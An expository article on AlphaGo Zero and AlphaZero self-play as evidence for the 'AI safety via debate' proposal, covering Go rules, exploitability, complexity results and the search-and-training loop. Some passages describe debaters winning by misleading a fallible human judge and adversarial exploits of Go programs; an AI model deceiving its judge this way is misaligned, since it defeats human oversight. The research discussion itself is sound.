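# Board-game self-play as evidence about cheap referees, from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

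## The claim about cheap referees, and the background it needs

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are programs that DeepMind presented in late 2017. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go, and AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method, also plays chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their predecessor AlphaGo began by imitating the moves of human experts, whereas the two later programs learned by self-play, playing games against copies of themselves and adjusting to the results. Both became superhuman, meaning stronger than the best human players in ordinary matches. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached this level starting from random play, with no knowledge of Go beyond the basic rules.

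The only outside judgement in this training came from a referee, a fixed program that checks whether moves are legal, detects the end of the game and names the winner. The referee is called cheap because it needs far less computation than playing well does. It does not distinguish good moves from bad ones. Some AI safety researchers took this as evidence on the broader question of whether a judge far weaker than the players can still drive them to strong strategic computation.

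Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave the clearest published version of the claim in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check directly. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. To explain why a weak judge might be enough, Irving et al. compared debate to Go, writing that one can view "AlphaZero as our debate model with human judge replaced with rules of Go". They added that this gave them confidence that debate could reach superhuman performance.

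Their argument starts with a novice who is shown a Go position and the move AlphaZero recommends. The novice can't grade the move, because that takes a player roughly as strong as AlphaZero. But a second copy of AlphaZero can supply a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to see who has more points. The full reason the first move was good lies in a tree of possible continuations too large to show to a human. A single game between two strong players follows one path through that tree, and the result is evidence about the rest of it. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game can make a decent guess at which of them is better.

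The novice can judge only the game as a whole, though. Irving and colleagues observe later in the paper that an amateur with the complete record of a game still finds it hard to tell which moves were mistakes. The result is also evidence about the opening move only to the extent that the players are strong. If both overlook the same refutation, the novice will count the points correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the move.

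### Where else the comparison appears

Some months earlier, Christiano (2017) had drawn a related comparison but focused on the tree search, the part of the program that examines possible continuations before each move. His post of 19 October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called the program a proof of concept for a strategy of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them). AlphaGo Zero's neural network proposes moves, the search improves on them, and training then pushes the network to propose directly what the search found. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the training target keeps improving too. Christiano hoped to replace the search with something like "think longer", a process that would make a system smarter without changing what it aims at.

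In the earliest of these discussions, the referee came up only in the comments. One reader pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network's proposals from drifting away from reality. Christiano, who was drawing the analogy, agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than his own scheme in general, and more likely to be stable. Another commenter added that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, whereas a question-answering system that consults copies of itself gets no such signal.

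Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, used the game results for a narrower purpose, to judge whether training an advanced system by debate would take too many resources. Debate training is self-play on a game with a winner and a loser. Self-play had worked in Go and in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, which suggested to him that it might be fairly competitive as a general training procedure. But he noted that debate needs a human in the loop, which reduces the amount of training data, and that using a learned model to predict the judge's verdicts could create its own safety problems. He considered it a very open question whether honest argument is the winning strategy at all. His inference from Go is about the resources training requires, so it would hold even if the judge turned out to be easy to fool.

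### Three claims of different strength

The comparison between AlphaZero and debate can be used to make three quite different claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest version of the claim is that a cheap referee *can* suffice for superhuman play. One clean example establishes this, so a critic has to show that the programs relied on human games or hand-made Go features, that the referee did more than referee, or that the matches did not measure ordinary playing strength. A program's loss to a bizarre strategy that no human professional would use does not refute this claim, because superhuman only means better than the best humans in ordinary matches.

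A bolder reading holds that self-play under a cheap referee comes close to optimal play, a strategy that gets the best result that can be forced from every position. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post that appeared twelve days after the AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), described the program as reaching "skill levels approaching perfection" and asked how to compare it with known cases of perfect play. Such a comparison is useful because a win over a human shows only that the human was further from perfection. Several findings would count against near-optimality. An exact solver, a program or table that gives the true value of every position in a game or endgame, might often disagree with the trained program. A later program might beat it by a wide margin. Or some opponent might beat it reliably despite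 otherwise poor play, as happens in the cyclic attack on Go programs, which captures a large ring-shaped group of stones.

Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on near-optimal play, although they did not claim that self-play achieves it. They wrote that they knew of no theory that says why self-play should stably converge to optimal play, and that no practical system will play optimally anyway, so what matters is play close to optimal. Their case still depends on near-optimal play because their theorem, which connects fast judges with the large class of problems called PSPACE, is about optimal play. Debaters who are merely better than humans at debating would not be enough for the theorem.

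The claim that matters most for debate is that the same thing holds for fallible judges. The analogy with Go is weakest here. The rules of Go cannot be wrong about who won, because winning means having the higher count under those rules. In a debate, the human's verdict stands in for the truth or usefulness of what the debaters said, and it can be wrong about that, so more victories at Go would do little to support the claim. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic. They argued that above some threshold of judge performance, only the capacity of the debaters limits debate, and they called it an empirical question whether humans are above that threshold. Trials in which debaters win by misleading the judge, or in which the judge does no better with a debate than without one, would count against the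 claim about fallible judges.

### The rules of Go, and how little a referee has to do

John Tromp and Bill Taylor stated a complete set of rules for Go in ten short numbered lines on the web page *The game of Go*, and AlphaGo Zero used their scoring in training. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid or passing. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A move that fills an enemy chain's last liberty captures that chain, and its stones are removed. If a move captures nothing and leaves the player's own chain without liberties, that chain is removed instead, though many rule sets forbid such a suicide.

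Players can sometimes capture and recapture single stones on the same spot forever, a situation called ko, so to keep the game finite, no move may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Two consecutive passes end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for every stone of their colour on the board and one for every empty intersection in a connected empty region that borders only their stones. White usually receives extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second, and a fractional value such as 7.5 rules out ties.

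*Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a University of Alberta handout, works through a position on a board of two rows and three columns. It is White's turn:

```
     a   b   c
 1   .   B   .
 2   W   B   .
```

Suppose both players pass. Black scores four points, two for its stones and two for the empty points c1 and c2, which touch only black stones. The empty point a1 touches Black at b1 and White at a2, so neither player scores it. White scores one point for its one stone, so Black wins by three.

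Now suppose the players continue. The white stone at a2 has a single liberty, a1. If White passes, Black plays a1 and captures the stone. Black then has three stones and three empty points, and wins by 6. White cannot prevent this. A white stone on a1 would leave the white pair with no liberties, and if White plays c1 or c2, Black captures that stone by playing the other. The true value of the position is therefore 6 points for Black, although the current count is 3. A program can find the 3 by tracing which points connect to which, but finding the 6 requires looking ahead. This is quick on a board of six points, but on one of 361 points it is most of what players spend years learning.

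The same position shows why some groups can never be captured. After Black takes the white stone, the black chain encloses two separate empty areas, a2 on the left and c1 with c2 on the right. White would have to fill both to capture the chain, but White's stones would be removed as they filled the first, because Black would still have a liberty in the other. Players call such areas eyes. A group with two eyes is alive, and a group that cannot get two is dead even while its stones are still on the board. The ten rules don't mention "alive" or "dead", and AlphaGo Zero had to learn the difference from the results of games. Silver and colleagues also allowed it to fill its own eyes, a kind of move that they say all previous programs excluded.

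Human players usually stop early, agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but a referee that applies the rules literally cannot rely on such agreement. Silver and colleagues chose Tromp-Taylor scoring for training because human scoring conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the territory borders are settled. They scored tournament and evaluation games by Chinese rules. They also list the other knowledge built into the program. The network's input has the shape of the board, and both training and search use the fact that a rotated or mirrored Go position is equivalent to the original.

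Besides determining the winner, the rules gave the program the set of legal moves in every position. Its search also used the rules to simulate the board after any sequence of moves, and to score any simulation that reached the end of the game. The referee was therefore also a perfect simulator, available at any time. Nobody has such a simulator for a human judge, so a debater who wants to look ahead to the verdict needs a learned prediction of it, which can be wrong.

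### Optimal play, best responses and exploitability

Go is a zero-sum game: what one player gains the other loses. Write $v(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average result to player 1 when the two players follow strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits John von Neumann with the first proof, in 1928, that zero-sum games written as a table of strategies and payoffs have a solution of the form

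$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} v(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} v(\pi_1, \pi_2) = v^*.$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. Because the two sides are equal, an optimal player loses nothing by announcing the strategy in advance. The number $v^*$ is the value of the game. Such solutions also exist for games of finite length like chess and Go. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on one learning algorithm for several kinds of game, calls such optimal play "perfect defence", meaning that on average it never does worse than the value of the game against any opponent.

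The most damaging reply to a particular strategy is the best response to it. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, when it meets that reply:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1) = v^* - \min_{\pi_2} v(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

An optimal strategy has exploitability zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can win often and still be highly exploitable. Score a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The optimal strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a club has ten members, six of whom always play scissors, three always rock and one always paper. A newcomer who always plays rock beats six of them, ties with three and loses to one, for an average of +0.5 a game. The optimal player averages 0 against every member. The newcomer has much better match results, but anyone who notices the habit can switch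 to paper and win every time, so the newcomer's exploitability is 1, the highest possible. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half of the games and loses a quarter.

Self-play can go wrong in rock-paper-scissors. If a program adopts the best response to its own previous version in each round, it cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version beats the last one, but none is any less exploitable. Irving and colleagues describe a similar cycle for debate, in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because neither tells any, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. In Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, both players see everything, so optimal play needs no randomness, but that alone does not guarantee that self-play will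 find it.

Exploitability is harder to measure in Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. This is barely feasible for one two-player form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Go has around $10^{170}$. The measure is also crude for games that end in a plain win or loss. They note that a strong chess program with one beatable line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They therefore suggest asking how hard the weakness is to find, for instance how much training an attacker needs.

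They freeze the program under test, which turns the game into a problem for a single learner, and train an attacker against it with search and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). They tried this on their own reimplementation of AlphaZero, not on DeepMind's original. In Go, the attacker learned to beat the program however many positions the program searched before each move, although more search made the exploit take significantly longer to find. The attacker did not pass until the board was almost full. The program, which had predicted a win until then, passed and lost. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the program.

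That result counts against near-optimal play for this program, since it misjudged positions under the scoring its environment used, but it does not count against the claim of superhuman play. In chess, the same method beat an early version of the program but failed against versions with more training. Timbers and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of signal, because an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. They estimated that their chess program was weaker than Stockfish at its higher settings, so it was certainly not playing perfectly. A successful attack sets a lower bound on a program's exploitability, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough.

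## What complexity theory proves about games with a fast referee

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if an input of size $n$ takes it at most some fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For example, a program can score a finished game of Go by visiting each point a few times to trace the connected regions, so a board twice as wide takes it about four times as long. Exponential time grows much faster, and the number of steps may double whenever the input grows by one. The theorem behind the debate proposal shows how much a polynomial-time judge can find out from players who never make a mistake.

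### How the judge's reach grows with the number of moves

To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The questions $H$ can settle then depend on how much the debaters may say before it judges.

If the debaters tell $H$ nothing, it has to answer the question $q$ alone and can settle only the problems in P, which have polynomial-time algorithms. If one debater may supply a witness $x$, a piece of evidence for the answer, $H$ can settle the problems in NP, where every "yes" has a witness that is easy to check. For example, a judge who cannot factor a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Irving and colleagues liken the first case to supervised learning, in which a model learns from correct answers, and the second to reinforcement learning with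 a single agent.

Some answers have no such witness. If Alice says that Alaska is the best place for a holiday, nothing she can show the judge proves that there is no better one. But Bob can object by naming Bali, and if the judge prefers Bali, Alice loses. Against a perfect opponent she therefore has to open with the best destination there is, although the judge only ever compares two places. In symbols the question has become

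$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y),$$

or "is there a statement $x$ such that $H$ sides with Alice whatever Bob replies?" Every further statement adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" ($\exists$) and "for all" ($\forall$). If the number of statements may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

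The lecture slides *PSPACE-Completeness. Games* (Minea, 2019) order the classes as P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME, where EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though almost all researchers believe it is.

Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. Their proof takes two lines because it uses a textbook result about quantified formulas, but an example in the same paper shows why it works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie below 50. If she gives the true number, 15, she has committed herself to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10, and Bob disputes that half. If she says 16, he disputes the lower half. She then has to split the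 disputed half in the same way, and after at most seven splits she is defending a wrong count for a single number. The judge tests that one number for primality and otherwise only adds and subtracts. If the limit were 200 digits long, nobody could test every number below it, but fewer than 700 splits would be enough.

The same halving works for any computation that fits in polynomial memory. It can pass through at most exponentially many states before it repeats one, so after about as many splits as the memory has bits, Alice and Bob disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out itself. Polynomial-length debates under such a judge can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work out the result by trying every line of argument in turn and reusing the same memory.

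### A formula played as a game

Quantified formulas are the standard example of a PSPACE problem, and a small one is easy to play by hand. Take

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z:\ (x \lor y) \land (y \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Alice chooses whether $x$ is true, Bob then chooses $y$, and Alice chooses $z$. Alice wins if the part after the colon comes out true. The referee puts the three values in and checks the three brackets. These are all the possible games:

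| $x$ | $y$ | Result if $z$ is true | Result if $z$ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| true | false | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| false | true | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| false | false | Bob wins | Bob wins |

The last two brackets are both true only when $z$ differs from $y$, which Alice can always arrange because she moves last. But if she starts with $x$ false, Bob can make $y$ false, and she can no longer make the first bracket true as well. She should therefore start with $x$ true, which lets her force a win. To know this, she has to consider both of Bob's possible replies and her answer to each, while the referee sees only the game they actually play.

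If Alice must instead choose both $x$ and $z$ before Bob chooses $y$, Bob can win every time by copying her value of $z$. The referee and the table are unchanged, but Bob now has the winning strategy instead of Alice. The referee's program does not contain the strategy for either version.

With 100 variables, the referee still reads through the formula only once, while the table has about $10^{30}$ entries. Deciding which player can force a win in such games is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that every other problem in PSPACE can be converted into it in polynomial time. A fast general method for it would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE fast. A problem that meets the second condition, whether or not it is in PSPACE, is called PSPACE-hard.

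### Go, chess and shogi on boards of growing size

These ideas apply to a board game only if the board can grow, because a fixed board has finitely many positions and so there is no growth to measure. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard*, showed how to turn any quantified formula into a Go position on an $n \times n$ board that Black can win exactly when the formula is true.

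In their position, the whole game depends on whether one very large white group survives. Black has surrounded it except for one small gap, which opens into a narrow corridor. White tries to run along the corridor to white stones that already have two eyes, while Black constantly threatens to close it. The corridor forks once for each variable. White chooses the branch at some forks and Black at others, just as Bob and Alice take turns choosing values. After the last variable, White picks one of the brackets and Black picks a variable in it, and the corridor leads back to the fork for that variable. Black captures the group if the run has already passed that spot, and otherwise White gets through. A player who departs from this pattern of play at any point loses within a few moves.

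Go is PSPACE-hard even without a fight across the whole board. *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* (Wolfe, 2002) shows this with positions made of many small areas separated by live stones. Each area has a game tree of only polynomial size, so the difficulty comes from deciding where to play next.

J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete. This is a stronger result than PSPACE-completeness because it means that every algorithm for the problem needs exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P equals PSPACE. Demaine and Hearn point out in *Playing Games with Algorithms* that it is one of the few true lower bounds in the field.

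*A Note on Computational Complexity of Kill-all Go* (Zhang, 2019) explains Robson's method and applies it to a variant in which Black tries to capture every white stone. The method starts from a different formula game, in which the variables already have values. On each turn, White changes one variable to true or Black changes one to false, and neither may immediately undo the other's last change. White wins if the formula is true when it is White's turn. On the Go board, each variable becomes a ko, and its value depends on who captured there last. White's endangered groups have escape routes that follow the structure of the formula. Since the players can flip the same variables back and forth, the number of moves has no polynomial limit.

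Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* (1981) gives the corresponding result for chess. The usual way to enlarge chess is to keep one king a side and add other pieces in proportion to the board's size. Adachi, Kamekawa and Iwata published the equivalent paper for shogi in Japanese, *n×n盤面上の将棋の指数時間完全性について* ("On the exponential-time completeness of shogi on an $n \times n$ board", 1987).

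### Ko rules and the length of the game

*Go Complexities*, a survey of these results, points out that Go's EXPTIME-completeness refers to the game under Japanese rules, a condition players sometimes leave out. Those rules forbid immediate recapture in a ko but allow longer cycles, and if the players keep one going, the game has no result. Chinese rules and the Tromp-Taylor rules ban every repetition of a whole-board position, a restriction known as superko.

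Superko forces every game of Go to end, but in general it makes the game harder to analyze. Whether a move is legal depends on the earlier positions in the game, so two identical boards can have different values. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) describes this difficulty as the graph-history interaction problem. A game can still last exponentially many moves before the players run out of new positions, and keeping track of the old ones can take exponential memory. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with that much memory.

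In chess, the three ways of treating long games lead to three different classes. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, collect the results, and Go follows the same pattern until the last row:

| Treatment of long games | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial limit on length | PSPACE-complete | In PSPACE |
| Long cycles allowed | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
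| No position may recur | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE, exact class open |

Robson conjectured in 1984 that the open case is EXPSPACE-complete too. His method for chess and checkers did not carry over to Go. Hearn noted in a message to a computer-Go mailing list that neither half of the EXPTIME proof works under superko. In a mailing-list thread that Castelán Castro (2018) started, Tromp explained that Go problems can be harder than PSPACE only if they involve ko fights, and that under Japanese rules ko fights are enough, assuming that EXPTIME and PSPACE differ.

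Bläser and Czerner have now settled a version of the open case. They show that Go under Chinese rules is EXPSPACE-complete when the input includes, along with the board, a compact circuit that computes whether a given arrangement has occurred before. They leave open the complexity when the players start with only a position, or with a position and a plain list of the earlier ones.

Their circuit also shows that a referee can check each move quickly and still need exponential time for a whole game. A superko referee has to compare each new board with all the earlier ones, and that list is exponentially long if the game has lasted exponentially long. Under Japanese rules each check is quick, but the referee may have to make exponentially many of them. Irving and colleagues' theorem requires polynomially many statements, which is why their own example from Go is "turn limited".

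A polynomial limit on moves puts Go in PSPACE. A program can extend a sequence of moves until the game ends, record who won, then back up one move and try the next alternative. It only has to store the current sequence, because it can rebuild the board from that. It can also enforce superko, since the sequence contains the whole history. A well-known textbook by Christos Papadimitriou proves that a version of Go with no exponentially long games is PSPACE-complete, and Hearn warned that other writers had cited the proof as if it covered ordinary Go.

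AlphaGo Zero's games ended after two passes or after 19 × 19 × 2 = 722 moves, a limit given in Silver and colleagues' methods and repeated in course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). With 361 points and a pass to choose from, each move takes 9 bits to write down, so the exhaustive search could store its current line in less than a kilobyte. The search time could be enormous, however, because there may be as many as roughly $10^{1847}$ lines. With a limit of $2n^2$ moves on an $n \times n$ board, the generalized game is in PSPACE, and neither Robson's theorem nor the open question about superko applies to it.

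The capped game is probably still PSPACE-hard. Lichtenstein and Sipser did not consider a cap, but their construction seems to fit within one. Each move in White's run through the corridors, and each black reply, fills an empty point, and if both sides play the intended moves there seem to be no captures until the end. The run therefore takes fewer than $n^2$ moves, which leaves more than $n^2$ for capturing the big group and settling the rest of the board. However, AlphaGo Zero's games started from an empty board, and placing the stones of the constructed position would use up some of the allowed moves. A full proof would have to check that enough remain.

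Ladders make the conclusion more plausible. A ladder is a chase in which every attacking move leaves the fleeing group with one liberty. Crâşmaru and Tromp proved in 2000 that deciding whether the group escapes is PSPACE-complete, and Bläser and Czerner note that a ladder cannot loop, so its length is polynomial. Robson's construction, by contrast, cannot work under the cap unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal, which few researchers expect.

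### From perfect players to trained ones

None of these theorems is about a 19×19 board. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledged that a large table could in principle contain a winning strategy for that board, and that their result does not directly apply to play from an empty board. Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, shows that an empty board can be a special case. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, but John Nash proved, without giving a strategy, that the first player can always win from an empty board.

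An enormous number of possible lines of play is not evidence that a game is difficult. In Nim, players remove tokens from heaps, and Fraenkel observes that a moderately large game of Nim has more possible moves than chess, although its winning strategy is very easy. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of ones in each column. Fraenkel asks whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. The exponential lower bound rules this out for arbitrary positions on ever larger boards, but the question remains open for the ordinary 8×8 game.

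Hardness also refers to the worst case. A proof needs only one family of difficult positions, and the ones in these papers are elaborate artificial structures. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein doubted that players could easily reach their chess positions from a reasonable start. Allowing approximate answers can also make the problem much easier. *Generalized Shogi, Chess, and Xiangqi are Constant-Time Testable* (Ito, Nagao and Park, 2019) gives algorithms that read only a constant-size part of the board, however large the board is, and distinguish with high probability between winning positions and positions far from any winning one. Superb play in the positions that come up in real games therefore neither contradicts the hardness results nor shows that a program has solved a PSPACE-hard problem. Hearn, who had spent a good deal of time trying to settle the complexity of Go with superko, did not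 think these questions were really relevant to computer Go.

The theorem's assumption that both players play optimally matters most for the claim about fast referees. In the version of the formula game where Alice has to choose $z$ before Bob chooses $y$, Bob can always win by copying her choice, so the formula is false. If he fails to notice this strategy, Alice wins, and anyone who relies on the result will conclude that the formula is true, even though the referee made no mistake.

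The hardness results give a reason to expect such failures from practical programs. A trained network does a fixed amount of computation per move, and a tree search with a fixed number of visits multiplies that by a constant. If P and PSPACE differ, no player that runs in polynomial time can be optimal in every position of a PSPACE-hard game as the board grows. For chess with no limit on game length, the exponential lower bound proves this without assuming that P and PSPACE differ. Some later debate protocols therefore try to limit how much computation the honest player needs.

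Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and wrote that they did not expect tractable learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE. Their conclusion that, in theory, only the models and their training need limit debate also depends on being free to choose the judge. The theorem supplies a suitable $H$ for each problem, whereas a human judge may not have the abilities a given problem requires. In Go, the rules already provide a suitable judge. Whether a program can learn strong moves from that judge's verdicts depends on how it learns, which the proof does not address.

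## How a win or a loss trains a Go program

In AlphaGo Zero, the network guides the search and then learns from the search's results, a loop that interested Christiano. The program stores every position from its self-play games with the result of the search there and the game's eventual winner, and training adjusts the network to predict both more accurately.

The network's input is the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour of the player to move. It needs some history because the rules forbid repeating a position. It outputs a policy and a value. The policy $p$ is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, that rates how promising each move looks before any search. The value $v$ is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move, where 1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss.

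### One step of the search

The search builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. For every move $a$ from a position $s$ it keeps three numbers: the probability $P(s,a)$ that the policy gave the move, the number of visits $N(s,a)$ so far, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions that the search has evaluated after that move. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

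$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The sum under the root sign is the number of visits to all the moves from $s$ together, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, and the average value then decides.

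The network evaluates the new position once. Its policy output supplies the probabilities for the next moves, and its value output is passed back up the path to the root. For each move on the path, the search adds one to the visit count and includes the new value in the move's average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. Earlier Go programs also estimated a position's value by playing fast games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero doesn't, so the referee scores a simulation only if it reaches a finished game.

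Here is one such step with invented numbers. The search has made 100 visits to three candidate moves, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1:

| Move | Probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The next simulation goes through C because the search has hardly explored it, even though A has the better average and a much higher probability. Suppose the simulation reaches a position where C has led to a capture, and the network values that position at 0.65. C's average rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Its bonus falls to 0.14, but its total is now 0.29, so the search tries C again. If the network had valued the position at −0.55, C's total would have dropped to 0.09 and the next simulation would have gone to A.

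AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Suppose C keeps getting good evaluations and the final counts are 400 visits for A, 160 for B and 1,040 for C. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. The counts are more reliable than the average values because two lucky evaluations can give a move a high average, but it gets hundreds of visits only if its value stays high. The program also mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search sometimes tries moves the policy considered very unlikely.

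### What the network learns from a finished game

Each stored position comes with two targets. The target for the policy is $\pi$, the share of visits that went to each move, which in the example is 0.25 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.65 for C. The target for the value is $z$, the result of the game for the player to move: 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues combine them in one loss, a number that training tries to make small:

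$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution, $\pi$, and the policy's, $p$, and it is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$. In the last term, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters, $\theta$, and $c$ is 0.0001. This term keeps the parameters small so that the network does not just memorise its games.

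In the example, the policy gave C a probability of only 0.10, and the cross-entropy is 1.74, compared with 0.86 if the policy had matched the search exactly. If the network predicted a value of 0.1, the squared error is 0.81 after a win and 1.21 after a loss. Each training step draws 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and changes $\theta$ slightly to lower their average loss. Afterwards the policy gives moves like C more weight, so the next search in a similar position begins roughly where this one ended.

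In AlphaGo Zero, game results also decided which network produced the training games. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero had no such test and always generated games with its latest parameters. It still became superhuman, so the test was not essential. AlphaZero also allowed the game result $z$ to be 0 for a draw.

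The referee did not decide every training game. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned when its own value estimates fell below a threshold, so the label $z$ for those games came from the program's judgement that it had lost. Silver and colleagues had the program play a tenth of its games to the end to measure how often this judgement was wrong, and they set the threshold so that it would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

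### From one result to a target for every move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way. Wu points out that the program has very little data for learning to estimate a position's value, "only one noisy binary result per entire game". Every position in a game is labelled with the same result, including positions where the eventual winner had nearly lost. A program with only these results would need a great many games to work out which of some 200 moves had mattered.

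Each searched position gives the policy a separate target that rates all the legal moves against each other. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in the DeepMind post *AlphaGo Zero* that the program "becomes its own teacher". That is a fair description of the policy target, which comes from the program's own network and the simulated rules, but the value target still comes from the game's result.

A network can learn from a search that it guides itself, because judging a position is often easier after the decisive moves than before them. In the example, the policy did not account for the capture that C would lead to, but the value output rated the position as good once the stones were off the board. The search carried that rating back to the root, and training then adjusted the policy to favour C before any search. The search used computation to apply the network's judgement of the later position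 to the earlier one, and the rules were the only outside information it added.

This works only if the value output is roughly right, and at the start it is random. It can improve most easily near the end of the game, where simulations can reach finished boards that the rules engine scores exactly, and where a player with a large lead will usually win even if both players are poor. Once the network can evaluate late positions, searches from slightly earlier ones can rely on those evaluations, and so on back towards the opening. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well the current way of playing does and using those estimates to improve it.

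Their claim that the search plays better than the policy is empirical. They write that the search probabilities "usually select much stronger moves". According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the main condition is that the value estimates in the search are accurate enough. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* adds that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy if the search does not visit every move at the root, and proposes an alternative that samples moves without replacement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, notes that this version provably improves on the policy, a guarantee that is unusual for this family of searches.

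There is also a mathematical explanation of what the visit counts compute. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the distribution of visits approximates the solution of

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y} \Big[ \sum_a Q(a)\, y(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(p, y) \Big].$$

Here $y$ ranges over all ways of dividing probability among the moves. The sum is larger when $y$ puts more probability on moves with high values. The KL divergence measures how far $y$ is from the network's policy $p$, so subtracting it keeps the best $y$ close to $p$. The weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits $N$, so as the search gets longer, the best $y$ depends less on the policy and more on the values.

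The paper also bounds how far the actual visit shares can differ from this solution, under the simplifying assumption that the solution stays fixed during the search. With $|A|$ legal moves, no single share is off by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. For 362 moves, this bound is 0.18 after 1,600 visits but 0.88 after 50, which is hardly a constraint. So AlphaGo Zero's long searches matter for the quality of its training targets. But the solution is only as good as the values $Q$ used to compute it. If the network misevaluates some kind of position and the search is too shallow to reveal the mistake, the policy target will repeat it. Only game results can then correct it, and only if such positions come up in self-play and the opponent punishes the error.

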